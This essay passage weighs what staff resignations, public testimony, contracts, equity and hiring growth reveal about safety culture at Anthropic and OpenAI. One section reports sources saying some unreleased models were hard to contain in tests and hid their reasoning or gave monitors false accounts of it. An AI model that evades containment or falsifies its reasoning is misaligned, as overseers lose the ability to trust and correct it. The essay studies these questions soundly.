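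Most of this evidence compares two companies and doesn't show how either one changed. The difference between them may also come from people changing jobs, since some of the staff who worried most about safety left OpenAI for Anthropic. Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, both did so in 2024.

Coxon said that his colleagues had recently started to use the words "crunch time" and "endgame" in ordinary conversation (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). If they were right, Anthropic was approaching the moment that, on CA23's reading, it had been saving its lead for. Coxon thought the company was still racing, but also that American AI companies had become more likely to agree on a slower pace.

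Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. So his worry is mainly that Anthropic's models are improving faster than its methods for controlling them.

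Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This gives the deferral claim some support, because it suggests that growth has not put indifferent people in charge. But Marks also said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, even though, on his account, the people with the most power to slow down are the most worried.

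Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, the month the company dropped its promise to pause. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his farewell letter, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't explain why he was leaving, and he said he had seen this difficulty throughout his time there, so the letter is not much evidence that it got worse.

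Outsiders who follow Anthropic closely also have mixed views of its culture. Mowshowitz considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, in a post that also covers the journalist Kelsey Piper's October 2026 reporting from inside the company.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The investigation was based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

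Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this would lose sales, but it might keep most of its lead because it could still use the models to speed up its own research.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which suggests its leaders shared at least some of these doubts.

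The article's strongest claim of decline is that executives have become out of touch with how severe the risks are. Some employees feared that those executives would choose profit over safety. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Marks's remark about senior staff. Executives might take extinction seriously in general but underestimate the problems with a particular model, or the complaint might come mostly from one company while Marks was describing the other.

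Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so it is unlikely that a few disgruntled people invented the dispute. But they are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and some sources in these debates work elsewhere.

### Who leaves and who speaks

The number of public resignations will probably rise as a company grows, even if its conduct stays the same. If one employee in a thousand resigned in protest each year, a company with 500 employees would have one such resignation every two years, and a company with 5,000 would have five a year.

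The share of a particular group that left is more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's roughly 30 researchers on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. That is a high rate, but some of them may have left for better jobs, and the count comes from a critic of the company.

Contracts also affect which former employees speak publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened in its exit papers to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Piper exposed the terms in Vox, Altman apologized and OpenAI dropped them. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements, and said that summer that it would not enforce them against people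 who raised safety concerns. Former employees have therefore been freer to criticize since 2024, so part of the later increase in criticism may be due to that freedom rather than to worse behavior by the companies.

Confidentiality rules still limit what people can reveal. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said the company needed to explain what kind of information it meant. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to avoid specifics. That may be why public testimony is mostly about culture and mood, which outsiders can't check, rather than particular tests or decisions.

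Employees' shares in the company can discourage them from resigning or make it easier. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in early 2026 to $1.5 trillion at its listing, so a given stake became worth about four times as much, before allowing for newly issued shares. An employee who must stay another two years to earn those shares now gives up about four times as much by leaving. Someone who already owns their shares and can sell them may be rich enough to resign and say anything the law allows.

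The Chinese report describes internet users who want everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. This would be useful to know, though wealth doesn't make someone's account false. Its influence on who speaks out probably means that testimony will come disproportionately from early employees, who have earned the most stock and are also the most likely to remember a smaller and perhaps more cautious company.

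### How hiring changes a company

After only three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI. When a company hires this quickly, its culture can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 percent of a company's 200 employees would support a costly delay for safety. If the company then hires 1,800 people, of whom 30 percent would support it, overall support falls to 35 percent. It falls further if the people who care most about safety are also the most likely to resign.

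A company with a reputation for caution may attract people who share its concerns, and Amodei says some recruits chose Anthropic because of particular safety practices. Senior staff have more influence than new recruits, so the average employee's view may matter less than it seems. But employees can affect a company's decisions by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they helped bring Altman back. At Anthropic, employees can also have the final say on one board seat.

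An anonymous survey could measure these changes much better than resignations do. By September, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed the July 2026 letter asking for help in slowing AI development, according to Nolan. But we can't tell from a petition what share of staff agree with it, and Amodei signed it too, so signing was hardly a protest against Anthropic's management.

Nolan also cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. This survey does give rates, but it covered researchers across the field and its questions were about the technology, so it doesn't measure whether employees trust their own companies. It would be more useful to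 ask the staff of each company every year whether their employer would delay a profitable model over a serious safety concern, and to report the answers of new and long-serving employees separately.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the work of employees who prioritize safety does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits he played down the risks of his own research for years because he loved the work, and he thinks others may be doing the same.

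Bengio also has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and the letter invites readers to join the effort. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so safety researchers who leave a frontier company have another place to work.

Bengio concedes that people inside these companies have far more information and resources than the public. They can also object before a decision is final. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) includes internal messages from a recent case in which staff got their way. If the most concerned employees leave, the company will probably replace them with people who are less likely to object.

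A safety team's departure slows a company down if the company can't sell a model until the team has finished its work, but makes the release more dangerous if the company releases the model anyway. OpenAI kept releasing more powerful models after many of its safety researchers left in 2024, which is a point in favor of staying.

Resignations can also have an effect outside the company. Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within a day, by Hopkins' count, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge in public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. Coxon may therefore have done more to slow the race by leaving than he could have by staying. Others who resign can't count on the same response, especially if resignations become routine.

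Employees who stay to have influence when it matters most are making a version of the deferral claim about themselves. They face similar temptations, because their shares may grow in value and there will always be another model to make safer. Coxon told TIME that many of his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. An employee who wants to avoid ending up in that position could write down now what would make them resign and give it to someone outside the company who will hold them to it.
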